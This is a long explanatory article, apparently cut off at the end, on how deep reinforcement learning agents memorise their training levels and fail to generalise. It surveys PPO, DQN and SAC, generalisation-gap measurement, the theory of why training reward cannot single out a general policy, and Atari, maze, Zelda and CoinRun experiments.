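# Memorisation and overfitting in deep reinforcement learning, and training on randomly shifted inputs

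## How reinforcement learning agents are trained, and what counts as memorising

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Such agents have learned to play video games from the screen image and to make robots walk, but many of them do badly when a familiar object appears in a new place. They have learned where things were during training and act as if everything were still there, which researchers call memorisation. One group of remedies shifts the agent's input coordinates or camera image by random amounts during training, so that the agent cannot rely on any particular location.

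### A corridor with five cells

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains the basic terms with a small environment, a vertical corridor of five cells. The agent can move up or down from the three middle cells. An episode, which is one run from start to finish, ends when the agent reaches either end cell. Entering the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0.

The state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next, which in the corridor is the cell the agent stands in. The observation is what the agent receives as input. The two are the same in the corridor, but they differ in a maze where the agent sees only what is straight ahead. Murphy points out that an image of a door could come from many different places, each of which may require a different action. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that maps observations to actions.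 The dynamics are how the state changes in response to an action. For example, pressing "down" moves the agent one cell lower.

The return is the sum of the rewards from now until the end of the episode, discounted so that later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. A Q-value is the expected return from taking a given action in a state and then following the policy.

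With γ = 0.9 and the best possible policy, moving down is worth 1 in the cell next to the goal, 0.9 in the middle cell and 0.81 in the cell above that. Moving up from the middle cell wastes two steps and is worth 0.729, so down is the better choice. If γ were 1, moving up would be worth as much as moving down, and the values would not help the agent choose between them. If γ were 0, only the step into the goal would have any value.

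### How the network learns

The agent starts without these values and has to work them out from experience. Two broad approaches recur in the research on memorisation.

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best known one, proximal policy optimization (PPO). The network gives each possible action a probability, and the algorithm runs the current policy for a batch of steps. For every action in the batch, it estimates the advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than a value estimate had predicted for that state. It then changes the network's weights to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

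Adjusting a policy several times on one batch can change it too much and ruin a working policy. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. This version averaged 0.82 on seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Without any such limit, the average was −0.39, because training left the policy far worse than random on one task. After a few passes, PPO discards the batch and collects a new one with the updated policy, which makes it an "on-policy" method.

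Q-learning, the other approach, learns the Q-values, and the policy picks the action with the highest one. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) did this with a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play seven Atari games from raw pixels. It beat earlier learning methods on six of them and a human expert on three. Murphy describes many improved versions since.

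The odd thing about Q-learning is where its learning targets come from. For each step, the target is

target = reward + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state)

and the Q-value on the right is the network's own current estimate. This is bootstrapping. Suppose that in the corridor the network rates "down" in the middle cell at 0.5. The agent moves down, gets no reward, and arrives in a cell where the network's highest rating is 0.8. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so training moves the 0.5 some way towards 0.72. The right answer is 0.9, which means the target is wrong too, but it gets better as the estimate for the lower cell gets better. Information about the reward creeps up the corridor one cell at a time.

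The targets here change whenever the network does, unlike in supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known, fixed answers. Murphy compares the network to something "chasing its own tail". A common remedy is to compute the targets with an older, frozen copy of the network. The training data also change as the agent learns. Mnih and colleagues note that if the best-looking action is to go left, the next training samples will come mostly from the left-hand side. Their agent therefore stored its transitions (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer covering the latest million frames, and trained on random draws from it. This mixes data from old and new behaviour and lets the agent reuse a transition in many updates. Methods that can learn from such old data are called "off-policy".

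DQN has to compare every available action, which is practical for a joystick but not for motor commands that vary continuously. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes SAC, which handles continuous actions with two kinds of network. The critic estimates the future reward of an action in a state, learning from a replay buffer with bootstrapped targets much as DQN does. The actor is the policy, and it learns to favour actions with high estimates from the critic, with a bonus for keeping its choices varied. SAC trained a real four-legged robot to walk. The actor learns about reward only through the critic, so the critic's errors on unfamiliar inputs will carry over to what the actor learns about them. PPO, DQN's Q-learning and SAC all date from before 2019, but the December 2025 revision of Murphy's overview still lists them among the popular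 methods.

### Testing on the training environment

Researchers test image classifiers on photographs that were not in the training set. For years, most reinforcement learning research instead tested agents on the same environments they trained in. When Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two other algorithms on 49 Atari games, they scored each by its average reward per episode over the whole of training and over the last 100 episodes. PPO won 30 games by the first measure and 19 by the second, on which ACER won 28. Both scores came from games the agents played during training. *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, a later paper from OpenAI, where PPO was developed, likens this practice, common across the field, to testing on the training set.

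Researchers had reasons to judge agents by their training score. A classifier can get a perfect training score by storing the answers that come with its data, but a reinforcement learning agent must first find out which actions work, often from a reward that arrives thousands of steps after the action that earned it. Finding any good policy was therefore an achievement, and the training score measured it. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) add in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that "generalisation" traditionally meant coping with new states of the same environment.

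According to *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent with an unlimited supply of training environments only has to learn good policies efficiently, while an agent with a finite supply must also generalise to environments it has never met. Most benchmarks had a finite supply. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) observed that a typical simulator is a deterministic program whose only noise comes from an initial random seed. They argued that if the seed is fixed and the agent trains for long enough, it will encounter all of that noise and memorisation is inevitable.

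### Levels and the generalisation gap

To measure memorisation, researchers divide an environment into levels and keep some of them out of training. A level is one fixed instance of the environment, with its own layout, start and goal. Theoretical papers call it a context. In Kirk and colleagues' formal definition, the context stays the same throughout an episode and can determine everything about the environment except the set of available actions. The held-out levels come from the same generator as the training levels, but the agent never trains on them. Benchmarks such as CoinRun and Procgen generate their levels automatically for this purpose.

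The generalisation gap is the average return on training levels minus the average return on held-out levels. For example, if an agent gets an undiscounted reward of 1 for reaching the exit of a generated maze, its average return is the share of mazes it solves. Four hypothetical agents might score as follows.

| Agent | Training mazes | Held-out mazes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
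| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Random moves | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Agent A does better than B on the training mazes but not on new ones. Agent C has the same gap as A but solves more new mazes, because it learned the training mazes more thoroughly. The agent that moves at random has a gap of zero, which is a perfect score by this measure. Kirk and colleagues warn about this case and recommend judging agents first by their performance on the test levels, with the gap as a supplement. They add that a small gap gives some assurance that an agent will perform in deployment roughly as it did in training. The older way of testing could never reveal a gap, because it used the same levels for training and testing.

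### One agent in one maze

Memorisation, overfitting and failure under a changed distribution are easy to confuse, because in all three the agent performs poorly in new settings.

Memorisation is behaviour that depends on particulars of the training levels, such as positions or action sequences, and fails when those particulars change. For example, an agent trained in a single maze with the exit in the top right corner might learn to reach it every time. If someone then moves the exit to the bottom left, the agent still walks to the top right corner and stays there.

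An agent has overfitted when its average performance is better in training than on new cases from the same source. Suppose an agent trains on one maze from a generator that places walls and exits at random. It solves that maze every time, but only 20 in 100 of the generator's other mazes. The gap in success rate, 1.00 − 0.20 = 0.80, shows that the agent has overfitted, but not which details of the training maze it relied on. It may replay a fixed sequence of moves or head for a fixed spot.

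Suppose the exit is back in its original place, but the floor is covered with ice, so every move slides the agent two cells. The generator never produces icy mazes, and the agent fails again. This failure is poor evidence of memorisation because the distribution has changed. An agent trained on a million of the generator's mazes, with no generalisation gap, might fail here too. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction between "within-task" generalisation, to new seeds of one simulator, and "out-of-task" generalisation, to a simulator with different settings.

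A small gap between training and held-out scores doesn't on its own show that an agent is looking for the exit. If the generator puts every exit in the top right corner, an agent that always heads for that corner will do just as well on held-out mazes, and its gap will be zero. Only a maze with the exit elsewhere, which the generator never makes, would reveal the habit.

Zhang and colleagues also tested for memorisation more directly, by corrupting the reward. In one experiment, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart. They divided the possible states into three regions and multiplied the reward in some of them by random numbers fixed for each seed. An agent trained on a single seed learned the meaningless rewards. An agent trained on 100 seeds had too much to memorise, and followed the true reward until the corruption covered every region. This suggests that whether the same kind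 of network memorises depends a good deal on the variety of its training data.

Memorising is harmless if the agent's environment never changes. In a fixed maze, a memorised shortest route is as good as any other policy. The simplest reinforcement learning methods memorise by keeping a table with a separate entry for each state and action, and updating one entry does not change the others. Such a table is enough to act optimally in a small, fixed environment. Memorising becomes a problem when the agent has to cope with change. Kirk and colleagues give the examples of a medical system that meets new patients, a car that drives in a new city, and a robot that trained in simulation and then has to work in the real world.

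### Position, invariance and augmentation

Many of the details that agents memorise are positions, which can be absolute or relative. An absolute position is measured from a fixed origin, such as a map corner or the edge of the image. For example, an exit might be at (7, 3). A relative position is the location of one thing measured from another, so if the agent is at (2, 3), the exit is five cells to its right.

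If the agent and everything around it move ten cells to the right, the absolute positions become (12, 3) and (17, 3), but the exit is still five cells to the agent's right, so the best action is the same. A policy that chooses the same action in both cases is invariant to that shift, meaning that the shift doesn't change its output. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write invariance to a transformation *f* as π(a | s) = π(a | f(s)), so each action *a* has the same probability in state *s* as in the transformed state *f*(*s*). For a critic, the condition is Q(s, a) = Q(f(s), a).

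Equivariance means that the output changes to match a change in the input. If a maze is mirrored from left to right, an equivariant policy that went left in the original will go right in the mirrored version.

Data augmentation is training on transformed copies of the agent's experience. For example, if a record has the agent at (2, 3) and the exit at (7, 3), a copy could place them at (12, 3) and (17, 3), with the same action and reward. This copy adds 10 to both x-coordinates, whereas a random coordinate shift uses a random offset. Some methods mix the copies into the training data. Others, as Echchahed and Castro describe, penalise the network when its outputs for the original and the copy differ. The transformation has to suit the task. If the exit is to the agent's left, a mirrored copy that keeps the action "left" would teach the agent to walk away from the exit.

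Echchahed and Castro credit augmentation with two benefits, sample efficiency and generalisation, which need separate evidence. Sample efficiency is how well an agent does on its training task after a given amount of experience. If augmentation lets an agent master its maze in 10,000 steps instead of 100,000, that reduction is useful, especially on a physical robot. But the agent may still walk to the top right corner after someone has moved the exit, and its score in the training maze doesn't measure whether it will.

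## Why reward on fixed layouts does not single out a general policy

When every training maze has its exit in the top right corner, the reward does not favour an agent that looks for the exit over one that always walks to that corner. Which one training produces depends on other things, such as the network's architecture and initial weights. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares this to supervised learning, where many functions can fit the same data but few capture what produced it. Theoretical work formalises the problem, and some of it shows that reward on a finite set of levels can even favour the agent that memorises.

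### Levels as starting states

The standard model of a reinforcement learning environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a), a transition function T(s, a) that gives the probabilities of the next state, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, so the agent gains nothing from remembering how it reached the current state.

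A contextual Markov decision process represents levels by writing each state *s* as a pair (s′, c), where *c* is the context, or level, and s′ is everything that can change during play. Both the rewards and the dynamics can depend on *c*. Researchers usually test the agent on held-out levels without further training, so they call the test zero-shot policy transfer.

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) shows that this model is simpler than it looks when the agent can observe everything that affects rewards and dynamics. One of the paper's examples is Four Rooms, a grid of four rooms connected by doorways. The context sets the positions of the doorways and the goal, and the agent's starting position. The agent sees a picture of the whole grid, including the doorways and the goal. The picture doesn't show where the agent started,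 but that makes no difference once the episode is under way.

The agent observes φ(s) in state *s*. If the task is fully observed, two states that look the same to the agent always have the same rewards and dynamics. The context can't change during an episode, so any part of it that matters must already be visible in the first observation, φ(s₀). We can therefore treat the observations as the states of a single ordinary MDP, with the same reward function and dynamics for all levels. The level only determines the starting state. Two Four Rooms levels with different doorways become separate regions of the same MDP, and training on 200 levels means always starting from one of the same 200 states. The task is no easier, but generalising to new levels now means acting well in states the agent has never visited.

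The agent could have visited some of those states during training. Weltevrede and colleagues call a state reachable if some policy would have a non-zero chance of encountering it during training, and unreachable otherwise. A level is reachable if its starting state is. In Four Rooms, a new level is reachable exactly when some training level has the same doorways and goal. The two levels then differ only in where the agent starts, and the agent could have walked to the new start during training. If the goal has moved, no sequence of actions in the training levels leads to the new level.

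A policy that acts optimally in every reachable state will also act optimally in every reachable level. A lookup table could do this, so the paper questions whether it should be called "generalisation". The same policy may not act optimally in unreachable levels. Training reward depends only on what the policy does in reachable states, so two policies can agree on all of those, earn identical rewards, and behave completely differently everywhere else. In practice the reward constrains the policy even less, because it depends only on the states the policy visits. An agent that solves its maze by one route gets full reward regardless of what it would do if placed in another part of the same maze.

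### A cross with four colours

Weltevrede and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a tiny cross-shaped grid with a green goal square in the middle. The agent starts at the end of one arm and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Each of the four training levels has a different starting arm and background colour (blue, green, red or magenta). From the end of an arm, the agent can also step directly to the end of a neighbouring arm.

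In the blue level, the best path is down to the centre. Each of the other colours is paired with one of the other directions. Along the optimal paths, the background colour predicts the best action perfectly, and so does the agent's position. A policy that follows "blue means down" and a similar rule for each other colour earns as much reward as one that moves towards the goal.

The rules give different actions once the agent leaves those paths. If it steps across to a side arm in the blue level, the best action is left or right, although the background is still blue. Over all the reachable states, each colour appears equally often with each of the four directions, so colour does not help predict the best action.

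An agent sees less of this corrective evidence as it improves. PPO is on-policy, so once its policy is good, nearly all its data come from the optimal paths, where colour and action match. In 100 training runs, PPO learned the four levels almost perfectly but did not reliably solve the same task on a white background. A variant called Explore-Go, which starts its training episodes from scattered reachable states, did much better.

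The statement about correlations is exact, but it shows only that the agent could use the colour rule. PPO's failure on white is consistent with the network having used colour this way, but doesn't prove it. Even training on every reachable state would not force the agent to learn a general rule, because a table with an entry for each combination of colour and position seen in training would be right in all those states and have no entry for white. If a network does better than the table, it is because networks tend not to rely on inputs that don't improve their performance, and the strength of that tendency has to be measured by experiment.

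Learning accurate Q-values does not guarantee a general policy either. In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) study agents that learn from a fixed dataset, where methods often underestimate Q-values on purpose. Their example is a robot arm that must bring its hand to the centre of a circle. Its shoulder is at one of four evenly spaced points on the circle in training, and can be anywhere on the circle in testing. They prove that for some tasks with this kind of symmetry, two sets of Q-values can both give optimal behaviour in training while only one does so in testing. The successful set can be far less accurate than the other, as long as its errors are the same in all symmetrical positions. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks that learn the Q-values directly, and it relies on specially constructed cases. In their tests with ordinary networks on the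 arm, Q-values with symmetrical errors never did worse than the others.

### Features that track progress

The background colour in the cross is an artificial example, but real games have many similar features. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Song, Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, rewarding them for moving right. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of the image that most affect the network's output, highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen. An agent that runs the same level in the same way always reaches the same place at the same time, so the timer shows how far it has got. An agent given only the scoreboard to look at could still reach the training target of 5,000 points.

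They also trained agents with a black rectangle over the scoreboard and tested them on 11 unseen levels. The average score rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, where the standard deviation between runs was 40. The gains were modest, so the timer was probably one of several misleading features. The maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which slide backwards as Sonic runs forwards.

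Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting: the agent comes to depend on parts of the observation that have no bearing on how the environment works. To study it separately from other kinds of overfitting, they keep the underlying game the same and change only what the agent sees. The observation in level θ is

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here *f* produces the features that mean the same thing in every level, such as the character and the monsters. The function g_θ produces features that differ between levels, such as the background, and *h* combines the two. Unlike random noise, g_θ also depends on the state *s*, so within a single level the background can be as good a guide to the right action as the character's position. A policy can rely on *f*, on g_θ or on a mixture, and get the same reward.

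A policy that ignores g_θ completely earns the same reward in every level and has no generalisation gap, but training may not find such a policy. For a simple linear controller, the paper proves that gradient descent from random initial weights leaves some dependence on g_θ when there are too few levels, so a gap is unavoidable. There is no comparable proof for deep networks. The basic model is also a simplification because it puts *f* and g_θ in fixed, separate parts of the input, whereas the relevant objects in a real game move around the screen.

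Deep networks with the same training score can perform very differently on new levels. Song and colleagues trained 16 architectures on 100 levels of CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent gets 10 points for reaching a coin. Rounded to the nearest half point, 13 of the networks had a perfect training score of 10, but they scored between 3.0 and 6.5 on new levels. Training reward therefore gave no basis for choosing between those 13. CoinRun levels also differ in their layout, so misleading scenery can't account for all of these results.

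A network's architecture strongly influences which of the equally rewarded policies an agent learns, in a way that the number of parameters does not predict. In another experiment, agents saw only g_θ(s), so they could succeed only by memorising. Larger networks have more room to memorise, but among the three image networks tested, the larger ones memorised fewer levels. NatureCNN, the smallest, could memorise 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA, which is slightly larger, could memorise 2 but not 5, and the largest, an extended version of IMPALA, could not memorise even 2. The ranking on new CoinRun levels is the reverse, with the largest network doing best. Formulas that bound the generalisation gap of image classifiers were mostly too loose to predict the gap here.

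### When memorising earns more

In the cross, the colour rule earns as much as the general rule. Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a memorising policy can earn more than a general one. They call each training level an instance, and define it as a deterministic function from a sequence of actions to the states, observations and rewards that follow. An agent that repeats the same actions in the same instance therefore gets the same results, as if all the randomness had been settled when the level was created.

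When trained on a single level, the agent doesn't have to look at the screen, because its past moves determine what happens next. With several levels, it only has to work out which one it is in. It might recognise the background, or notice two enemies before the first platform if only one level has them there. It can then repeat the moves it has memorised for that level without checking what is ahead.

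The paper illustrates this with an example equivalent to a row of slot machines, to which we add our own numbers. Suppose there are 21 machines. The first pays one coin with probability 0.6, and each of the others pays one with probability 0.2. The best general policy is to play the first machine every time, which earns an average of 0.6 coins per play. We create an instance by fixing the payouts in advance for every possible sequence of plays. At each play, the probability that at least one machine will pay is 1 − 0.4 × 0.8²⁰, or about 0.995, so an agent that has memorised the payouts earns almost one coin per play. If it chose at random among the paying machines and repeated those choices on a new instance, it would earn about 0.26 coins per play, less than half of what the general policy earns. We would still choose the memorising agent if we compared the two only by training reward.

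Bertran and colleagues prove the general version. On the training instances, the best policy that can identify the instance does at least as well as the best policy that relies only on the underlying state of the game. In the environment as a whole, the policy that identifies instances can do no better than the general one, and it may do much worse. The conflict fades as the number of instances grows, because a large enough set behaves like the true environment. They also put an upper limit on the expected gap between a policy's value on *n* training instances and its value in the whole environment:

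expected gap ≤ √(2C² × MI / n)

*C* is the width of the range of possible values. MI is the mutual information between the training set and the policy, which measures how much someone could learn about the training levels by studying the policy. Quadrupling the number of levels would halve the limit if MI stayed the same. Because this is only an upper limit, a policy could carry a lot of information about its training levels and still do well on new ones. The formula also can't be used to predict how much information a particular network will store.

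Their experiment in CoinRun, where the maximum score is 10, agrees with the theory. They trained several agents on 500 levels and another on an unlimited supply of levels, then tested every agent on the 500 levels and on new ones.

| Agent | The 500 levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| 500 levels, baseline | 9.74 | 7.47 |
| 500 levels, with a penalty on large weights and parts of the image masked | 9.36 | 7.99 |
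| 500 levels, average of ten policies that each specialise in a subset | 9.54 | 8.23 |
| Unlimited levels | 9.14 | 9.05 |

The best and worst agents on the 500 levels swapped places on new ones. The baseline agent also reached the coin sooner than the agent trained on unlimited levels. The difference was almost 5 frames on the 500 levels, where episodes lasted 45 to 50 frames on average, but only 1.5 frames on new levels. These times varied a great deal from level to level, but a larger difference on familiar levels is what one would expect if the baseline agent was speedrunning them.

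The theory applies most directly to agents with a memory, such as the recurrent networks in this experiment. When part of the state is hidden, an agent needs its history to infer that part, but it can also use the history to identify which level it is in. Bertran and colleagues consider the problem less severe when the current observation contains everything the agent needs.

### Acting well without knowing the rule

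An agent trained on only a few levels may have no way to work out the general policy. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that such an agent should act differently from one that knows the policy.

In one thought experiment, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. With enough practice it can read all the maps in its training zoos perfectly, so training reward favours the map. But in a new zoo it may misread the unfamiliar map, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows.

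The map contains the otters' exact location, so the task is fully observed. For a robot that can't reliably read the map, though, the location might as well be hidden. Ghosh and colleagues formalise this as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only part of the state, and "epistemic" refers to the agent's lack of knowledge. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over the MDPs that the environment could be. The training levels rule some of these out and make others more or less likely, which gives a posterior distribution. Each episode starts with an MDP drawn at random from the posterior, and the agent has to act without knowing which one it is.

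For example, an agent whose training mazes all had the exit in the top right corner can't tell whether the reward came from reaching the exit or the corner, so both possibilities remain in the posterior. In a maze with the exit somewhere else, a sensible plan would be to go to one and, if no reward comes, go to the other.

The central result is that, if the true environment is drawn from the prior, a policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return at test time, given the training data. As in other POMDPs, the best policy generally needs memory, and the best policy without memory may have to choose some actions at random. A fully known MDP always has an optimal policy that needs neither memory nor randomness.

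For example, in a guessing game, an agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to name its category. Each wrong guess loses the agent 1 point, and it keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right or has used 20 guesses. Suppose that, based on its training, a new picture has a 90% probability of showing a shirt and a 10% probability of showing a coat. An agent that always says "shirt" makes 0.1 × 20 = 2 wrong guesses on average. An agent that remembers its previous guesses can say "shirt" and then, if that is wrong, "coat", which averages 0.1 wrong guesses.

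An agent without a memory should guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1, which means saying "shirt" 75% of the time and "coat" 25% of the time. It then makes about 0.6 wrong guesses on average, far fewer than if it always said "shirt".

On the training pictures, where the agent knows every answer, the memory strategy and the fixed strategy both score a perfect 0. Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN agent on the game with 10,000 pictures. When the agent got a new picture wrong, it repeated that answer until time ran out. Two modified versions, one that guessed at random after its first mistake and one that worked by elimination, had the same training performance and did better on new pictures.

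A policy can be the best choice in most of the possible environments and still do badly on average. Suppose that pressing a button earns 1 point per step in 99% of possible environments but loses 200 points per step in the other 1%. Always pressing the button is the best policy in 99% of cases, yet it loses about 1 point per step on average. An agent that presses it at random half the time loses half as much, and one that never presses it loses nothing. The paper also proves that a general-purpose bonus for random behaviour, such as the one in SAC, can fail badly. The right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is. For example, an agent should go straight for the exit in a maze it knows but may do better to wander in an unfamiliar one.

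None of this matters if a single policy is optimal in every environment that the posterior allows. How often real tasks come close to that is an empirical question, and the theory can't determine a suitable prior for a neural network. Ghosh and colleagues approximate the posterior by training four PPO policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels, with a penalty for disagreeing with the combined policy. They call this approximation crude. With 200 training levels, their method beat ordinary PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With 50 training levels in the maze game, ordinary PPO's return on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it had started from.

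## Experiments that test agents on levels they have not seen

An agent that memorises can earn the same training reward as one that generalises, so researchers need a test that differs from training. The earliest tests used Atari games, which came without separate test levels. Researchers made small changes to the games and checked whether the agents' scores dropped. Later experiments trained agents on a fixed number of levels and tested them on others, which was a much harder test.

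### Memorised button presses in Atari games

The Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) explains that some games made up for this by computing a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers and moving one step along it on every frame, even during the title screen. Because a human takes an unpredictable time to start playing, each game began at a different point in the sequence. A computer program has no such delay, so on the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard platform for Atari research, almost every game started in the same state and the same actions always had the same result.

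An algorithm called the Brute exploits games that respond identically to the same actions every time. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes how it records what it has tried and the resulting scores, replays the best sequence so far, and occasionally makes a random move in search of a better one. It does not need to interpret the screen. In an earlier comparison, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

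Hausknecht and Stone looked for a disturbance that would defeat memorised sequences and leave other agents alone. They took two agents from earlier work, both produced by an evolutionary algorithm. One had evolved in the undisturbed games, and the other in games where a random action replaced its own on about one frame in 200. They then ran both on 61 games with three kinds of disturbance:

- Making the agent wait for a random time at the start, up to 499 frames, hurt both agents.
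- Replacing actions with random ones hurt the memorising agent badly, even at a rate of one frame in 200.
- Repeating the agent's last action at random moments hurt the memorising agent just as much and had very little effect on the other.

Machado and colleagues recommended random repetition, which they called "sticky actions", as the standard. On each frame, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action and ignoring the new one. If the agent keeps choosing the new action, it has a 1 in 16 chance of waiting two frames or more. An agent that watches the screen can adjust to this, but a fixed sequence of button presses soon goes out of sync with the game. Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN on five games.

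| Game | Brute, undisturbed | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, undisturbed | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN on two of the games without sticky actions and on none with them. Machado and colleagues preferred sticky actions to random starts because a game with a random start is still deterministic afterwards, and methods like the Brute still do well in it. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for training reinforcement learning agents, turned sticky actions on by default. Sticky actions usually lowered the scores of DQN and its successor Rainbow, but Rainbow still scored higher than DQN.

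### Why small disturbances miss most memorisation

DQN's steady scores show that it responded to the screen and was not replaying a sequence of actions. They don't show that it had learned to play the games properly, because an agent that responds to the screen can still have memorised the level. It may have learned what to do in each place it has seen and nothing about places it hasn't.

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 grid mazes and tested them on new ones. The agents had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones, and the highest possible reward was 2.1 in every maze. In the simplest type of maze, the best agents with convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, got the full 2.1 in training whatever the number of mazes. On new mazes they averaged −0.1 after training on 10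 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

They then tested whether the Atari remedies could expose the overfitted agents without new mazes. They put the agents back in their training mazes and added sticky actions, random starting positions or both, but scores stayed high. Under sticky actions, an agent trained on 10 mazes scored almost the same as one trained on 10,000, although the first did very badly in new mazes.

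This is probably because a sticky action leaves the agent only a cell or so from where it would otherwise be. After training in that maze for a very long time, the agent has been in the neighbouring cell before and knows the way from there. In terms of the theory, a sticky action moves the agent from one reachable state to another, whereas the states of a maze with different walls are unreachable. Random starts have the same weakness, because the walls and objects stay where they were.

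Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues also used the disturbances during training, to see if they would prevent memorisation. In some of the training mazes, they gave each object's reward a fixed 50% chance of changing sign. A good object in one maze could be a bad object in the next, so agents could score well only by learning the mazes one by one. Without any disturbance, agents scored 2.0 on 1,000 such mazes and about 1.2 on 10,000. Agents trained with random starts, sticky actions or both could still learn the smaller sets almost perfectly, although random starts slightly raised scores on new mazes.

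Noise during training can help more than this in other games. In CoinRun, OpenAI replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones throughout training on 500 levels. This improved performance on new levels more than penalties on large weights, dropout (which switches off random parts of the network), or masking parts of the image did. OpenAI expects the benefit to vary a lot between environments. So noise may be worth adding to training, but an agent that scores well on familiar levels with noise still needs to be tested on new levels.

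The type of network also affected how well agents did on new mazes, where objects were in different places. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it can recognise an object in a position where none appeared during training, whereas a fully connected network has separate weights for each position. After training on 100 ordinary mazes, fully connected agents averaged 0.9 on new mazes and convolutional agents 1.2. A larger convolutional network scored 1.4, even though it was the best of the three at memorising 10,000 meaningless mazes. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues attributed the advantage to a match between network and task, because an object in the ordinary mazes is worth the same wherever it is. When rewards depended on the individual maze, all the networks did badly on new ones.

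### Worse than random after training on one level

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained agents on as few as one level. They used a simplified version of the dungeons in *The Legend of Zelda*, where the player must pick up a key and leave through a door without being killed. The game had five human-designed levels, and the researchers wrote a generator that could produce many more. They trained four agents in each condition and tested each agent 30 times on each set of levels.

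| Tested on | Random play | Trained on level 0 | Trained on level 4 | Trained on levels 0–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 0.26 | **6.97** | −0.51 | **6.95** |
| Level 1 | 0.17 | −0.45 | 0.99 | **7.17** |
| Level 2 | −0.11 | −0.53 | 0.04 | **7.20** |
| Level 3 | −0.07 | 0.07 | −0.35 | **8.17** |
| Level 4 | 0.18 | −0.58 | **5.93** | 1.91 |
| Hard generated levels | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 2.37 |

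Bold marks levels the agents had trained on, where the maximum score is 8 or 10. Agents trained on a single level did well on it, but on the other designed levels they scored below random play in five cases out of eight. Agents trained on four levels scored above random play on the fifth, but only 1.91 out of 8.

Agents that trained on a new generated level in every episode did better on generated levels, scoring about 4.5 out of 6.87 on the hard ones. In this version of the training, levels started easy and became harder as the agent won. But these agents scored only 0.88 on level 4, less than the agents trained on four designed levels. The gap was wider in Frogs, a game about crossing roads and rivers, where agents trained in the same way won 57% of the hard generated levels and none of the five designed ones.

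Justesen and colleagues describe how agents trained on generated levels can overfit to the generator. Testing on held-out levels from the same generator can't reveal this. In Solarfox, one of their games, agents trained on generated levels did about as well on human-designed levels as on generated ones, so the problem depends on how closely the generated levels resemble the ones the agent is meant to play.

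### How many levels it takes to close the gap

OpenAI built CoinRun to measure how many training levels an agent needs to play unseen ones well, a question the early experiments had left open. In every level, the player starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right, with obstacles in between. OpenAI trained agents with PPO on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for roughly two million episodes, so an agent with 100 levels played each of them about 20,000 times.

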